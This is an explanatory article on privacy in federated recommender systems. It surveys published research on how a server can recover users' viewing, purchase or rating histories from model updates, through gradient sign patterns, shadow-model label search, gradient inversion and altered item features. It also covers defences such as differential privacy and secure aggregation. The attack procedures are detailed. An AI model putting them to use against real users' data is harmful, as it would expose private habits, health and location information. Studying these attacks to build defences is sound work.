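# Privacy leakage in federated recommender systems and the protection that knowledge distillation gives

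## What does a federated recommender send from the device, and who can read it?

A recommender system ranks items, such as films, products, news stories or places, by how likely a particular person is to want them. It bases the ranking on records of what people have watched, bought, rated, clicked or visited. Most services gather these records, called interactions, in a data centre and train one model on all of them. In a federated recommender, the records stay on people's phones and computers. Each device calculates how the shared model should change to fit its user's history and sends that change to a central server, which averages the changes from many devices and sends the result back to the devices.

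In *Federated Collaborative Filtering for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommendation System* (2019), Ammad-ud-din, Ivannikova and colleagues presented what they believed was the first federated version of collaborative filtering, a family of methods that recommends things to a person based on what similar people liked. They were partly responding to European data protection law, which makes companies ask before they collect personal data. Many users never agree, and a recommender with little data recommends badly.

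One person's history is too short for a device to train a recommender alone. In the three public datasets used by Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems*, users average 106 interactions with films (MovieLens-100K), 31 with games (Steam-200K) and 8 with mobile phone products (Amazon Cell Phone), out of catalogues of 1,682 to 5,970 items. The device therefore has to send out something computed from the history, and how much that reveals depends on how the model works.

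### Scores and embeddings

A recommender with one user and four films holds a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for the user and another for each film. Training sets these numbers, without anyone deciding what they stand for. In the simplest design, matrix factorisation, a film's score is the dot product of the two embeddings, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If the user embedding is (1.0, 0.5) and Film A's is (0.4, 0.2), the score is 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Real embeddings are usually longer. Yuan and colleagues used 64 numbers for each user and each item.

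The user has watched Film A, so it is a positive item, and training pushes its score towards 1. But a viewing history holds only films the user chose, so a model could fit it perfectly by scoring every film at 1. To prevent this, the client (the user's device, with the local model on it) also picks some unwatched films at random, called negative items, and pushes their scores towards 0. Some of these will be films the user would love but has never heard of, and this error is accepted.

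Each training step changes an item embedding by

step size × (target − score) × user embedding,

and changes the user embedding by the same expression with the item embedding in last place, added up over all the films in the batch. With a step size of 0.2, one step looks like this:

| Film | Part in training | Embedding before | Embedding after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
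| A | watched, target 1 | (0.40, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | sampled negative, target 0 | (0.20, 0.40) | (0.12, 0.36) | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| C | sampled negative, target 0 | (−0.20, 0.60) | (−0.22, 0.59) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| D | unwatched and not sampled | (0.30, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.30) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The user embedding also moves, from (1.0, 0.5) to about (1.03, 0.48). Film A's embedding has moved in the direction of the user embedding, those of Films B and C have moved in the opposite direction, and Film D's has not moved. The device does not use the viewing record again, but the changed embeddings already contain information about it.

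Ammad-ud-din and colleagues used nearly the same expression but added a weight for the strength of the evidence for a preference. Each client computed a change for every item in the catalogue, rather than sampling negatives, and treated each unwatched item as a zero with low weight.

Many later systems replace the dot product with a small neural network. Perifanis and Efraimidis (2021), in *Federated Neural Collaborative Filtering*, built a federated recommender of this type. In the version that Yuan and colleagues attacked, the client joins the user embedding and the item embedding end to end, passes the result through layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, and squeezes the output into a score r̂ between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

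−[r log r̂ + (1 − r) log(1 − r̂)],

where r is 1 for a positive item and 0 for a negative one. An item's change is no longer a plain multiple of the user embedding, because the network bends it, but the error still has one sign for watched films and the other for unwatched ones. Yuan and colleagues also tested a graph model, LightGCN, which blends each embedding with those of its neighbours in the graph of who interacted with what. On a single device that graph contains one user.

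### One training round

Federated recommenders divide the model into public parameters, which leave the device, and private parameters, which stay on it. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual split, in which the item embeddings and the scoring network are public and the user embedding is private. A round of training then has four steps.

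1. The server picks a batch of clients at random and sends them the current item embeddings, along with the scoring network if there is one.
2. Each client joins these to its own user embedding and trains on its positives and its sampled negatives. Yuan and colleagues had each client pass over its data 20 times per round.
3. The client keeps the new user embedding and uploads the changed public parameters, or the gradients that would produce the change.
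4. The server averages the uploads, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and the next round begins.

The process repeats until the model stops improving; Yuan and colleagues allowed up to 200 rounds.

The user embedding stays on the device because a server that had it could multiply it by the item embeddings, which it already holds, and work out the user's tastes. In *Federated Reconstruction*, Singhal, Sidahmed and colleagues (2021) call this recovery trivial and conclude that uploading user embeddings removes the privacy benefit of leaving the data on the device. Their method also avoids storing the embedding between rounds, which matters at scale because a given phone among millions will probably take part in training at most once. The client starts from a random user embedding and fits it to some of the local data with the item embeddings frozen. It then freezes the user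 embedding and updates the item embeddings. After uploading the changes to the item embeddings, it can discard the user embedding.

The server still receives quite detailed information. Suppose a MovieLens-100K user has 106 positives and the client draws four negatives for each. The upload then contains up to 530 film embeddings that differ from the ones the server sent and more than 1,100 that are identical, so the server can identify the films used in training by comparing the two sets. Yuan and colleagues point out that this list is harmless on its own because it mixes positives with negatives. The privacy of the viewing history depends on the server being unable to tell them apart. With weighted averaging, as in the algorithm of Singhal and colleagues, the client also reports how many examples it trained on.

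Downloads can leak information as well. When the catalogue is large, a phone may fetch only the embeddings of the items it needs, but the request then reveals which items those are. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built a system called FEDORA that addresses this with a cryptographic technique for hiding which entries of a table someone reads.

### How far the field has come

The 2019 system recommended almost as well as its centralised counterpart. On a MovieLens dataset of about a million ratings, Ammad-ud-din and colleagues measured a precision of 0.2993 for the top ten recommendations, against 0.3008 for the centralised version, and the average gap across their tests was below 0.5%. They concluded that the federated model worked "while fully preserving the user's privacy", and left attacks to future work. Later work contradicts that conclusion. *Private Federated Learning In Real World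 Application*, a 2025 paper from Apple by Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, states that federated learning "on its own does not provide privacy", since model updates carry information about the training data.

Research has grown quickly since 2019, but Mi and colleagues find that most of it still focuses on basic collaborative filtering and that the neglect of more practical settings holds back deployment. The newest work changes what clients exchange. *Federated Recommender Agents* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model on each device and has it upload short written explanations of why people in a certain situation make a certain choice, instead of model parameters. The raw histories stay on the device, and prompts tell the model to leave item names and personal details out of the text, though they can't guarantee that it will.

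There is little public evidence of federated recommenders in everyday use. The clearest case is at Google, where Singhal and colleagues trained a matrix factorisation model to suggest GIFs and stickers in a keyboard app with hundreds of millions of clients. Click-through on the suggestions rose by 29.3%. Singhal (2021), in *A Scalable Approach for Partially Local Federated Learning*, identifies the app as Gboard and adds that most of its users never took part in the training. In a closely related case at Apple, Ji and colleagues trained a model to pick which app should answer a request to the voice assistant, and tested it for two weeks on about 15 million devices. Tyagi, in *Scaling Federated Systems at Meta*, describes internal uses of federated technology in general terms.

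There is little evidence of federated recommenders in live use beyond these examples. *On-Device Recommender Systems* (Yin, Qu and colleagues, 2024) lists systems at Taobao and Kuaishou that run recommendation models on phones, but a model can run on a phone without being trained across phones. *Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) counts its own trial, with 22 participants, among the first live deployments studied over time, and describes earlier work as offline or simulated. Leakage measurements are also offline or simulated. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, simulated their clients from public datasets.

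### What counts as private, and who might look

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, separate several things an attacker might want to know, and other work on federated recommenders adds to the list:

- Single interactions. One purchase can show a habit, and one item in a health service can point to a treatment.
- Ratings. Mi and colleagues note that the size of a gradient can show whether a user rated an item high or low.
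- Places visited. When the items are restaurants, clinics or churches, the list of positives is a record of someone's movements.
- Attributes such as gender and age, which the user may never have entered anywhere but which often show in the pattern of choices.
- Social ties, in recommenders that train on who knows whom.
- The fact of taking part at all. This usually gives away only that someone uses a service, which is minor for a film site and less so for a service aimed at people with a particular illness.

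How much of this an observer can get depends on where the observer sits.

An honest-but-curious server follows the training protocol, but its operator studies the uploads it receives. The operator sees each client's upload before averaging and knows the model each client started from. The operator also knows the learning rate and the ratio of negatives to positives because the operator set them. Yuan and colleagues assume an observer with only this knowledge. The operator can store uploads and analyse them months later, and nothing on the user's device would show it.

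A malicious server has all of that information and can also alter the model it sends to one client. It can also choose which clients train in a given round so that averaging hides their individual updates less well.

Other clients are less able than the server to isolate one person's changes. They receive the averaged item embeddings and can compare one round's version with the next, but each difference combines many people's changes. The exception is a peer-to-peer design, which has no central server. Mi and colleagues describe devices in this design as passing their parameters directly to their neighbours.

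If the traffic is unencrypted, an eavesdropper on the network sees everything the server sees. With ordinary encryption, the eavesdropper sees only the timing and size of messages. If a client uploads only the embeddings that changed, message size still reveals roughly how many items the client trained on.

### Four protections

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on one record or one person. Let M be a procedure with randomness in it, such as "add up the updates, then add noise", and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, or in everything that belongs to a single person. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

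Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. Ji and colleagues used ε = 2 and δ = 0.000001 in their simulations. Since e² is about 7.4, no result can be more than about 7.4 times as likely with a person's data as without, apart from the tiny allowance δ. Someone who was 50% sure that the data were in the set could become at most about 88% sure. To get such a bound, engineers clip each update to a maximum size, then add noise in proportion to that maximum. The protection depends heavily on whether D and D′ differ by a record or by a person. A bound of ε for one interaction loosens to 106ε for a history of 106 interactions.

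Local differential privacy applies the same inequality on the device. D and D′ become any two histories the client might hold, and M produces the noisy upload, so the server never receives one without noise. The user does not have to trust the server, but more noise is needed because each upload must be protected on its own, not just as part of a sum. Recommender research often uses the term more loosely. Yuan and colleagues, for example, add Gaussian noise to each upload and describe its strength by a noise scale λ instead of an ε. A noise scale does not give a guarantee unless clipping or some other method limits the size of an update.

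Secure aggregation uses cryptography to give the server the sum of the clients' uploads without revealing any individual upload. In a simple form, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its upload and the other subtracts. Each upload then looks like noise to the server, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. Because the sum is exact, a user is protected only as far as the other clients' changes obscure that user's own. In a recommender, masking every embedding in a huge catalogue requires a lot of communication, and masking only the changed ones reveals which they are. *SecEmb* (Mai, 2025) describes a protocol that hides both the item IDs and the individual updates, and cuts communication by up to 90 times compared with earlier secure methods.

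Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the predictions of another, the teacher. If the teacher scores a film at 0.83, the student trains towards 0.83 instead of the 1 or 0 used in ordinary training. The student needs the teacher's scores but not its parameters, so the two models can have different sizes and designs. In federated distillation, clients therefore exchange predictions, often on a shared reference dataset, and keep their item embeddings on the device. Mi and colleagues mention one such recommender, PTF-FedRec, and classify it as a way to reduce communication. Distillation does not by definition limit what a prediction can reveal, add noise or hide uploads, so any privacy it gives has to come from predictions carrying less information about the user than parameters do.

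### Scoring an attack

Researchers who try to recover a user's interactions usually report an F1 score. It combines precision, the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, with recall, the share of the true positives that the attacker finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a client trained on 100 films, 20 that the user watched and 80 sampled as negatives. An attacker who names 25 films as watched and gets 15 right has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67, where a perfect attack would score 1.

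An attacker who picks 20 of the 100 films at random will pick 4 watched films on average. Precision and recall are then both 4/20, so F1 is 0.2. Yuan and colleagues tested random guessing on their three datasets and measured F1 scores of 0.2079, 0.2019 and 0.1998. This is the baseline for an attack that names as many films as the user watched. An attacker who can name any number of films can do better without any information. Labeling all 100 films as watched gives a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. An F1 of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence of a leak unless the attacker had to name a fixed number of items. The baseline also depends on the sampling ratio, and random guessing scores 0.5 when there is one negative for each positive.

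## How can a server work out a user's interactions from model updates?

After a training round, the operator of an honest-but-curious server can compare the item embeddings sent to a client with the ones the client returned. How easily the operator can infer the user's viewing history from the differences depends mostly on how the client trained.

### The list of changed items

Some clients train only on items that their user has rated. This works for star ratings because low ratings provide the contrast that other systems get from sampled negatives. The client then uploads changes for the rated items and zeros for all the others, so the server can see which items the user has rated. *Federated Hash Projected Latent Factor Learning* (2026) describes this leak in a recommender with binary embeddings, where an attacker only has to look for the non-zero entries.

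Recommenders that learn from views or purchases are less exposed because their clients also train on items with no recorded interaction, so the list of updated items includes both kinds. This mixing is a side effect of training, but designers of rating systems have deliberately copied it. Mi and colleagues describe clients that upload changes for randomly chosen unrated items to confuse the server. This can reduce accuracy because the server averages the false changes with the real ones.

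The negatives do little to hide a user's interactions if the client uploads more than once. In the algorithm that Yuan and colleagues published, a client draws new negatives every time it trains, while its positives stay the same. An operator who keeps the uploads can therefore look for items that are on every list. An average MovieLens-100K user has 106 watched films and 424 negatives drawn from the other 1,576, so an unwatched film has a 27% chance of being on any one list. By chance, about 114 unwatched films would be on both of the first two lists, 31 on all of the first three, and 8 on all of the first four, along with the 106 watched films. For an average user in the Amazon data, with 8 purchases and 32 negatives from a catalogue of nearly 6,000, two uploads would be enough to identify the purchases.

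Yuan and colleagues, whose attack uses a single upload, did not try this. A client can prevent it by drawing its negatives once and reusing them. It also fails against a phone that takes part in training only once, as most phones in a very large system probably will.

In the 2019 system of Ammad-ud-din and colleagues, each client computes an update for every item in the catalogue, so the operator cannot tell which items a user interacted with just by seeing which items have updates. It has to examine the contents of the updates.

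### One gradient step

A client that takes a single training step before uploading gives away far more than a list. Suppose the model is matrix factorisation, with the dot product s = u · v of the user embedding u and item embedding v squeezed into a score r̂ between 0 and 1 by the logistic function, r̂ = 1/(1 + e^−s). The client minimises the same loss as before,

L = −[r log r̂ + (1 − r) log(1 − r̂)],

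where r is 1 for a watched film and 0 for a sampled negative. The gradient for the film's embedding is the product of three derivatives:

∂L/∂r̂ = (r̂ − r) / (r̂(1 − r̂)), ∂r̂/∂s = r̂(1 − r̂), ∂s/∂v = u.

The factor r̂(1 − r̂) cancels, which leaves

∂L/∂v = (r̂ − r) u.

Since r̂ always lies strictly between 0 and 1, the number in brackets is below zero for every watched film and above zero for every negative. With a user embedding of (0.5, 1), two films might look like this:

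| Film | Label r | Score r̂ | r̂ − r | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | (−0.2, −0.4) |
| Sampled negative | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | (0.15, 0.3) |

The operator can sort the films without knowing the user embedding, because all the gradients from one client lie on a single line through the origin. The gradients for watched films are on one side of the origin, and those for the negatives are on the other.

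The operator still can't tell from the upload alone which group is the watched films. A user with the embedding (−0.5, −1) and all the labels reversed would have produced exactly the same upload. The first film's score would be 0.4 and its label 0, and 0.4 × (−0.5, −1) is again (−0.2, −0.4). But the operator set the sampling ratio. If each client draws four negatives for every positive, the smaller group is the watched films, and the operator has recovered the history without error from one upload. With one negative for each positive, the groups would be the same size, and the operator would need outside knowledge, such as which films are popular.

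### Ratings from two uploads

Star ratings are harder to recover because there are more than two possible labels, but *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proved that two successive uploads are enough to recover them. The paper was partly a response to the system of Ammad-ud-din and colleagues, in which clients sent their gradients to the server unencrypted.

In their setting the client minimises the squared difference between each rating and its prediction. Apart from constant factors, the upload for film j is

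G_j = (r_j − u · v_j) u,

where r_j is now the number of stars. The operator knows G_j and v_j but neither r_j nor u. As in the logistic case, the uploads for all the films lie along one line, so a single upload gives the direction of u. It does not give the length. For any length the operator cares to assume, there is a set of ratings that fits.

A second upload lets the operator work out the length of the user embedding u, which the first upload leaves open. Between the two uploads, u changes by the step size times the sum of (r_j − u · v_j) v_j over the rated films. If the operator assumes a length for u, it can calculate every term in that sum from the first upload. It can then work out which direction the second upload should have and check that against the actual upload.

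Suppose Film A has the embedding (1, 1) and Film B has (0.5, 1), and the first upload contains (2, 4) for A and (−0.5, −1) for B. Both lie along the direction (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, three possible user embeddings give these results:

| Assumed user embedding | Rating of Film A | Rating of Film B | Second upload: second entry ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 1.6) | 4.90 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
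| (1.0, 2.0) | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| (1.2, 2.4) | 5.27 | 2.58 | 1.88 |

If the entries of the second upload have a ratio of 1.83, the user embedding was (1, 2), and the user gave Film A five stars and Film B two. Chai and colleagues take a slightly different route to the same end. They write a film's rating in terms of one unknown entry of the user embedding, once for each upload. The rating has not changed in between, so they set the two expressions equal and solve for the unknown with a numerical method such as Newton's. The rating is then

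r_j = G_jk / u_k + u · v_j,

where k is any one of the entries. Reversing the sign of u also solves the equation, but it makes every rating negative, so the operator can discard that solution.

Chai and colleagues derived this result but did not test it as an attack on real uploads. It assumes that the client takes exactly one step per upload and that the operator sees two successive uploads from the same client. Their remedy was to encrypt the gradients. In *Privacy Threats Against Federated Matrix Factorization*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2020) loosened one of these conditions for two organisations that train on the same items. They argue that a user embedding hardly changes near the end of training, so an attacker can treat it as fixed and combine gradients from several steps. They too left for future work the question of how many ratings an attacker could recover, and how accurately.

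### What longer local training hides

Most clients take many training steps before uploading. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, each client makes 20 passes over its data in batches of 64 examples, which comes to about 180 steps for an average MovieLens-100K user and 20 for an average Amazon user. The operator sees only the embeddings before the first step and after the last.

In matrix factorisation, the user embedding moves during training, so an item's total change is a sum of steps in slightly different directions. This has a limited effect on the pattern because r̂ − r keeps the same sign throughout. A neural network blurs the pattern more because each item moves in its own direction, which depends partly on the item's embedding. Yuan and colleagues also trained with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient according to its recent size, so a large change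 in an embedding does not necessarily mean a large error.

All this makes it hard to work out the labels directly from the upload, but the operator can still test guesses. It knows the client's starting model and training settings, so it can repeat the client's training with guessed labels and see whether the result resembles the upload. A model that an attacker trains on guessed or substitute data for this comparison is called a shadow model.

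### Guessing the labels and checking them

Yuan and colleagues first checked whether the comparison was informative. For each user, they trained one model on the true labels, as the real client would. They trained a second on the same labels but with a different random starting point for the user embedding, and a third in which they also reversed the label of one randomly chosen item. They then measured the Euclidean distance from the first model's embedding of that item to each of the other two models' embeddings of it. The test was correct if the second model's embedding was closer than the third's.

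On Fed-NCF, the federated recommender with a neural scoring network, the test was right for 93.9% of users on MovieLens-100K, 97.6% on Steam-200K and 99.9% on Amazon. On Fed-LightGCN, the graph-based version, it was right for 79.7%, 90.5% and 91.15%. With four negatives for each positive, always answering "negative" would be right about 80% of the time. The 79.7% result is no more accurate than that, but the others are clearly better.

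The comparison works even though the shadow model's user embedding starts from different random numbers. A probable reason in Fed-NCF is that the user and item embeddings are concatenated before they enter the network. The direction an item's embedding has to move to raise its score then depends largely on the network's weights, which the operator has.

The preliminary test assumes that the attacker knows every label but one, whereas a real attacker knows none. Yuan and colleagues' attack therefore starts from random guesses and improves them. For a client whose upload shows 100 changed items, the attack works as follows.

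1. The operator compares the upload with the model that the client received and lists the 100 items that changed.
2. The operator labels 20 of them at random as positive and the other 80 as negative, to match the sampling ratio.
3. The operator trains a shadow model on these labels.
4. For each item, the operator measures the distance between its embedding in the shadow model and its embedding in the upload.
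5. The operator takes the 20 items with the smallest distances as correct guesses and fixes their labels.
6. The operator gives the remaining items new random labels and goes back to step 3, until enough items have a fixed positive label.

The random labelling in step 2 gets only about 4 of the 20 positives right, but it gets about 64 of the 80 negatives right, so 68 of the 100 labels are correct before any training. The shadow model therefore mostly resembles the client's, and an item with a wrong label tends to stand out because training pushed it in the wrong direction. As the operator fixes more labels, the next shadow model should resemble the client's more closely, provided that most of the fixed labels are right. An early mistake stays in the data for all later rounds.

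The operator chooses what share of items to fix in each round. Yuan and colleagues used 20% and found that smaller shares generally gave better results but needed more rounds. At 20%, the operator trains at most five shadow models per user, each requiring about as much computation as the client's own training. This is manageable for one user, but the total becomes large if the operator wants the histories of millions.

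### What the attack recovered

Yuan and colleagues compared the shadow-model attack with random guessing and with a clustering method, K-means. The K-means attack divides the changed items into two groups with similar embeddings and names the more tightly packed group as the positives, on the theory that one person's choices resemble each other more than random items do. The F1 scores were:

| Attack | Target | MovieLens-100K | Steam-200K | Amazon |
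|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | either | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| K-means | Fed-NCF | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shadow model | Fed-NCF | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| K-means | Fed-LightGCN | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Shadow model | Fed-LightGCN | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

If an attacker reached these scores on Fed-NCF by naming as many items as the user has positives, they would correctly identify about 63 of an average user's 106 films, 21 of 31 games, or 5 of 8 phone products. That would give a good picture of the user's tastes, but it would not by itself prove that the user bought any particular item.

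In their survey, He and colleagues say the attack has an accuracy of more than 90%. That figure matches the preliminary test, in which the attacker already knows all the other labels, so the F1 scores better indicate what a server could do in practice.

Fed-LightGCN resisted the attack better on all three datasets. Yuan and colleagues think this is because more of what it learns is stored in its user embeddings, which stay on the device. On MovieLens-100K, the average user embedding in Fed-NCF barely moved from its starting point during training (a deviation of 0.014, against 0.61 for item embeddings), while in Fed-LightGCN it moved about two-thirds as far as the item embeddings (0.43 against 0.64). The explanation doesn't fit the Amazon data, where Fed-NCF's user embeddings moved further than its item embeddings but the attack still scored 0.65. Yuan and colleagues used the idea to develop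 a defence that penalises changes to the item embeddings and reduces accuracy less than adding noise does.

Yuan and colleagues sorted the users of MovieLens-100K and Steam-200K into 20 groups by number of interactions and found that the attack worked better on groups with fewer interactions, especially in Fed-LightGCN. They suggest that a longer history produces a more complicated user embedding, which is harder to imitate for an attacker who sees only the item embeddings. History length is not the only factor, since the attack scored slightly lower on Amazon users than on Steam users, even though Amazon users have the shortest histories. The result matters for real services, where many users have only a few interactions and might assume that these reveal little.

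Random guessing is a weak baseline for this attack. Clients draw their negatives at random from the whole catalogue, which consists mostly of items that few people choose, whereas the positives include many popular ones. An operator who picked the best-known items on the list would very probably beat 0.20 without training anything. Yuan and colleagues did not report a result for this method, but their attack improved in most cases when they gave it a list of the most popular 10% of items to favour in its first guesses. The operator of a real service could usually get such a list from public charts or sales figures.

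Lim and colleagues tested their system, in which devices upload short texts written by a language model, by matching the uploaded records against the catalogue to identify the original items. They compared the results with those from random retrieval and from naming popular items. Complete records gave better results than random retrieval, but every attack that used the separate fields of a record did worse than naming popular items, so those attacks are not evidence that the upload reveals anything about the individual.

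### More uploads and more background knowledge

Gradient inversion is a broader family of attacks that researchers have tried on many kinds of federated model. In its most common form, the attacker makes up training data, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the data until this gradient matches the one the client sent. Guo, Wang and Qu (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, compared the main types and judged this one the most practical, although they found its performance unsatisfactory. The alternatives either depended on too many special conditions or were easy to detect.

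Recommenders are harder to attack because the user embedding never leaves the device. The attacker has to guess both the embedding and the labels, and many wrong combinations can reproduce the same gradient. In the rating example, every assumed length of u fitted the first upload. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?*, conclude that earlier inversion attacks fail on federated recommenders because of this lack of constraints. Their method, MGradInv, looks for data that reproduce the gradients from several training steps at once.

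Deng and colleagues tested MGradInv on federated recommenders and found that the extra gradients reduced the reconstruction error and kept the search from settling on wrong answers that happen to fit. The proof by Chai and colleagues requires gradients from neighbouring steps, but MGradInv still clearly benefited from gradients up to 230 steps apart. An operator could therefore use uploads from a client that takes part only now and then.

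The attack worked best early in training and got worse as the model converged, probably because the errors shrink as the model learns, and the gradients shrink with them. If so, the shortcut that Gao and colleagues proposed has a drawback. It assumes that the user embedding does not change, which is closest to true late in training, when the gradients contain the least information. Because the attack works best early, stopping the collection of updates once the model is good would be too late to protect users.

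Another recent attack, CiCo-MIA, assumes that the attacker knows more. He and colleagues describe it as using interaction data from several clients to build a shadow version of the whole recommender, whereas the attack of Yuan and colleagues imitates one client at a time. CiCo-MIA then uses a causal model of how users and items depend on each other to estimate and remove the influence of interactions that would otherwise mislead the attacker. He and colleagues note that its success may depend on how representative the interaction data are. An honest-but-curious server would not normally have such data, but a company might if it used to train its recommender centrally, or if it trains on some users' devices and holds the records of others who gave consent.

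### A test that found little leakage

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FedCRF*, found no serious leak when they tested a system they had built for shops that want to learn from each other without sharing customer records. Each client is a whole shopping domain, such as kitchenware or food, and it uploads embeddings that a language model computes from product descriptions. The researchers used a similarity-based attack, in which the attacker intercepts one product's embedding, finds the products with the most similar embeddings, and guesses that the people who interacted with those products also interacted with the first.

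The F1 scores ranged from 0.009 to 0.054. They were highest when the attacker used only the most similar product, and fell as the attacker added more. Guo and colleagues conclude that the system protects its users effectively.

These scores are much lower than the 0.67 that Yuan and colleagues reached, but they aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed. Yuan and colleagues had to pick a user's positives from a list in which one item in five was positive, whereas Guo and colleagues had to pick a product's customers from all the users in the domain. The average kitchen product in their data has about 14 customers among 18,028 users, so naming 14 users at random would score roughly 0.0008. The attack scored 0.0133, about 17 times as much. On the data from a British online retailer, it scored 0.0538, about six times the random level. The embeddings therefore help the attack somewhat,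 but it is still poor at identifying customers.

The attack also leaves out most of what makes model updates dangerous, since it doesn't compare an upload with what the client had before or train a shadow model. It relies on the tendency of similar products to share customers, and it requires the attacker to know who those customers are, which is already private information. The low scores may also be partly due to FedCRF's design, because each upload combines the behaviour of thousands of people and consists largely of product information. The test can't separate these explanations, and it provides little evidence about a recommender in which each client is one person.

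A successful attack shows the minimum that a system leaks, but a failed one shows only that that method did not work. When Yuan and colleagues attacked Fed-NCF on Steam-200K, K-means scored 0.25, barely above random guessing, while the shadow-model attack scored 0.67. If they had tried only K-means, they could have reported that the uploads were nearly safe.

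## What can be learned by a server that cheats, or by other users?

An attacker with a better search can learn far more from the same uploads. *RAIFLE* (Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, 2025) attacked the same neural recommender as Yuan and colleagues and raised the F1 score on MovieLens-100K from 0.593 to 0.983. If the attacker named as many films as the user had watched, that score would mean finding about 104 of an average user's 106 films, up from about 63 with the shadow-model attack.

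RAIFLE is mainly about an operator who cheats by altering the items that clients train on. However, its attack on the recommender did not require cheating, so an honest-but-curious operator could run it on ordinary uploads.

### A guided search for the labels

The operator knows the item data X and the model θ that the client received, the model θ̂ that the client sent back, and the client's training procedure g. The attack looks for the interactions I′ that minimise

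L(θ̂, g(X, θ, I′)),

where L is the squared distance between the real upload and a simulated one. In other words, it looks for the set of clicks that would have produced this upload if the client had trained on them.

An operator can't try every possible labelling of 530 films. Pham and colleagues therefore let each label take any value, not just 0 or 1, and rewrote the simulated training so that a computer can calculate how a small change in each label affects the result. The search starts from random labels, simulates the client's training, shifts all the labels to bring the simulated result closer to the upload, and repeats. Yuan and colleagues instead redraw the uncertain labels at random after each simulated run, so they learn less from each run.

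The operator doesn't know the user embedding either, so the search adjusts a guess at that embedding along with the labels. The search compares the simulation with both the uploaded scoring network and the uploaded item embeddings, but Pham and colleagues found that the item embeddings alone were enough.

Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The attack averaged 0.998 on MovieLens-100K and 0.960 on Steam-200K. Its F1 score on Steam was 0.923, against 0.671 for Yuan and colleagues. However, the two teams prepared the Steam data differently (users averaged 10.4 games in one version and 31 in the other), so the MovieLens comparison is safer.

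Each simulated client started from a randomly initialised model, as in the first round of training, so the scores may not apply to a client that joins when the model is already well trained.

Pham and colleagues also tested their attack against the defence that Yuan and colleagues proposed, which penalises changes to the item embeddings. The defence cut the attack's F1 scores to 0.382 and 0.316. These are still higher than the earlier attack's scores against the same defence (0.215 and 0.206), but labelling every item positive would give 0.33, so these results show little leakage.

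### Altering the items

Cheating helps a server when the upload contains no separate entry for each item. In learning to rank, for example, which is the task behind web search, a shared model scores each result from a list of features, such as how well its text matches the query. The phone trains this model on the user's clicks, which all change the same few weights, so their effects overlap.

Suppose a ranker has three weights that start at zero and is trained for one step on squared error. The weights then change in proportion to the sum of the clicked items' features. The real features might be (1, 0, 1) for Item A, (0, 1, 0) for Item B and (1, 1, 1) for Item C. The operator could replace them with random numbers, such as (0.3, 0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.8).

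| Items clicked | Update with real features | Update with random features |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 1, 1) | (1.0, 1.0, 0.7) |
| C only | (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.8) |

No search could separate the two cases using the real features, but the random features make each combination of clicks distinguishable. Pham and colleagues proved that, for a simple loss like this one, the search has a single best answer if no item's features are a linear combination of the other items' features. This condition requires at least as many model parameters as items.

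They also describe a second method, fingerprinting, in which the operator sets chosen features to zero so that only certain items can affect certain weights. Random noise is simpler to produce and harder to spot, and they used it in their main tests. They took two collections of search data, MQ2007 with 46 features per result and MSLR-WEB10K with 136, and simulated the clicks. Each query had up to ten results. These are the AUC scores for simulated users who were browsing for information:

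| Data | Ranking model | Queries per user | Real features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ2007 | linear | 4 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| MQ2007 | linear | 16 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| MQ2007 | neural, 16 hidden units | 16 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| MSLR-WEB10K | linear | 12 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| MSLR-WEB10K | linear | 48 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| MSLR-WEB10K | neural, 16 hidden units | 48 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

On the larger dataset, an operator would recover most of the clicks by replacing all the features, but would learn almost nothing without replacing any. Replacing only some of them may not be enough. In the last case in the table, replacing half of the features left the score at 0.50, and replacing three-quarters raised it only to 0.51. On MQ2007, replacing three-quarters of the features gave a score of 0.90 with the same neural model. A ranker that relies partly on features computed on the phone could therefore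 be much harder to attack, depending on the data.

In a third experiment, the phones computed all the features by running a standard vision model on images from the server, so the operator could change only the images. Pham and colleagues added small distortions to the images that made the extracted features resemble noise. The distortions left subtle but visible artefacts. The benefit was smaller because the attack already worked well on unaltered images. With a ranker of eight hidden units and four times as many images as features, the AUC rose from 0.924 to 0.978 for one vision model and from 0.775 to 0.924 for another. With a linear ranker, the distortions hardly helped and sometimes made the attack slightly worse.

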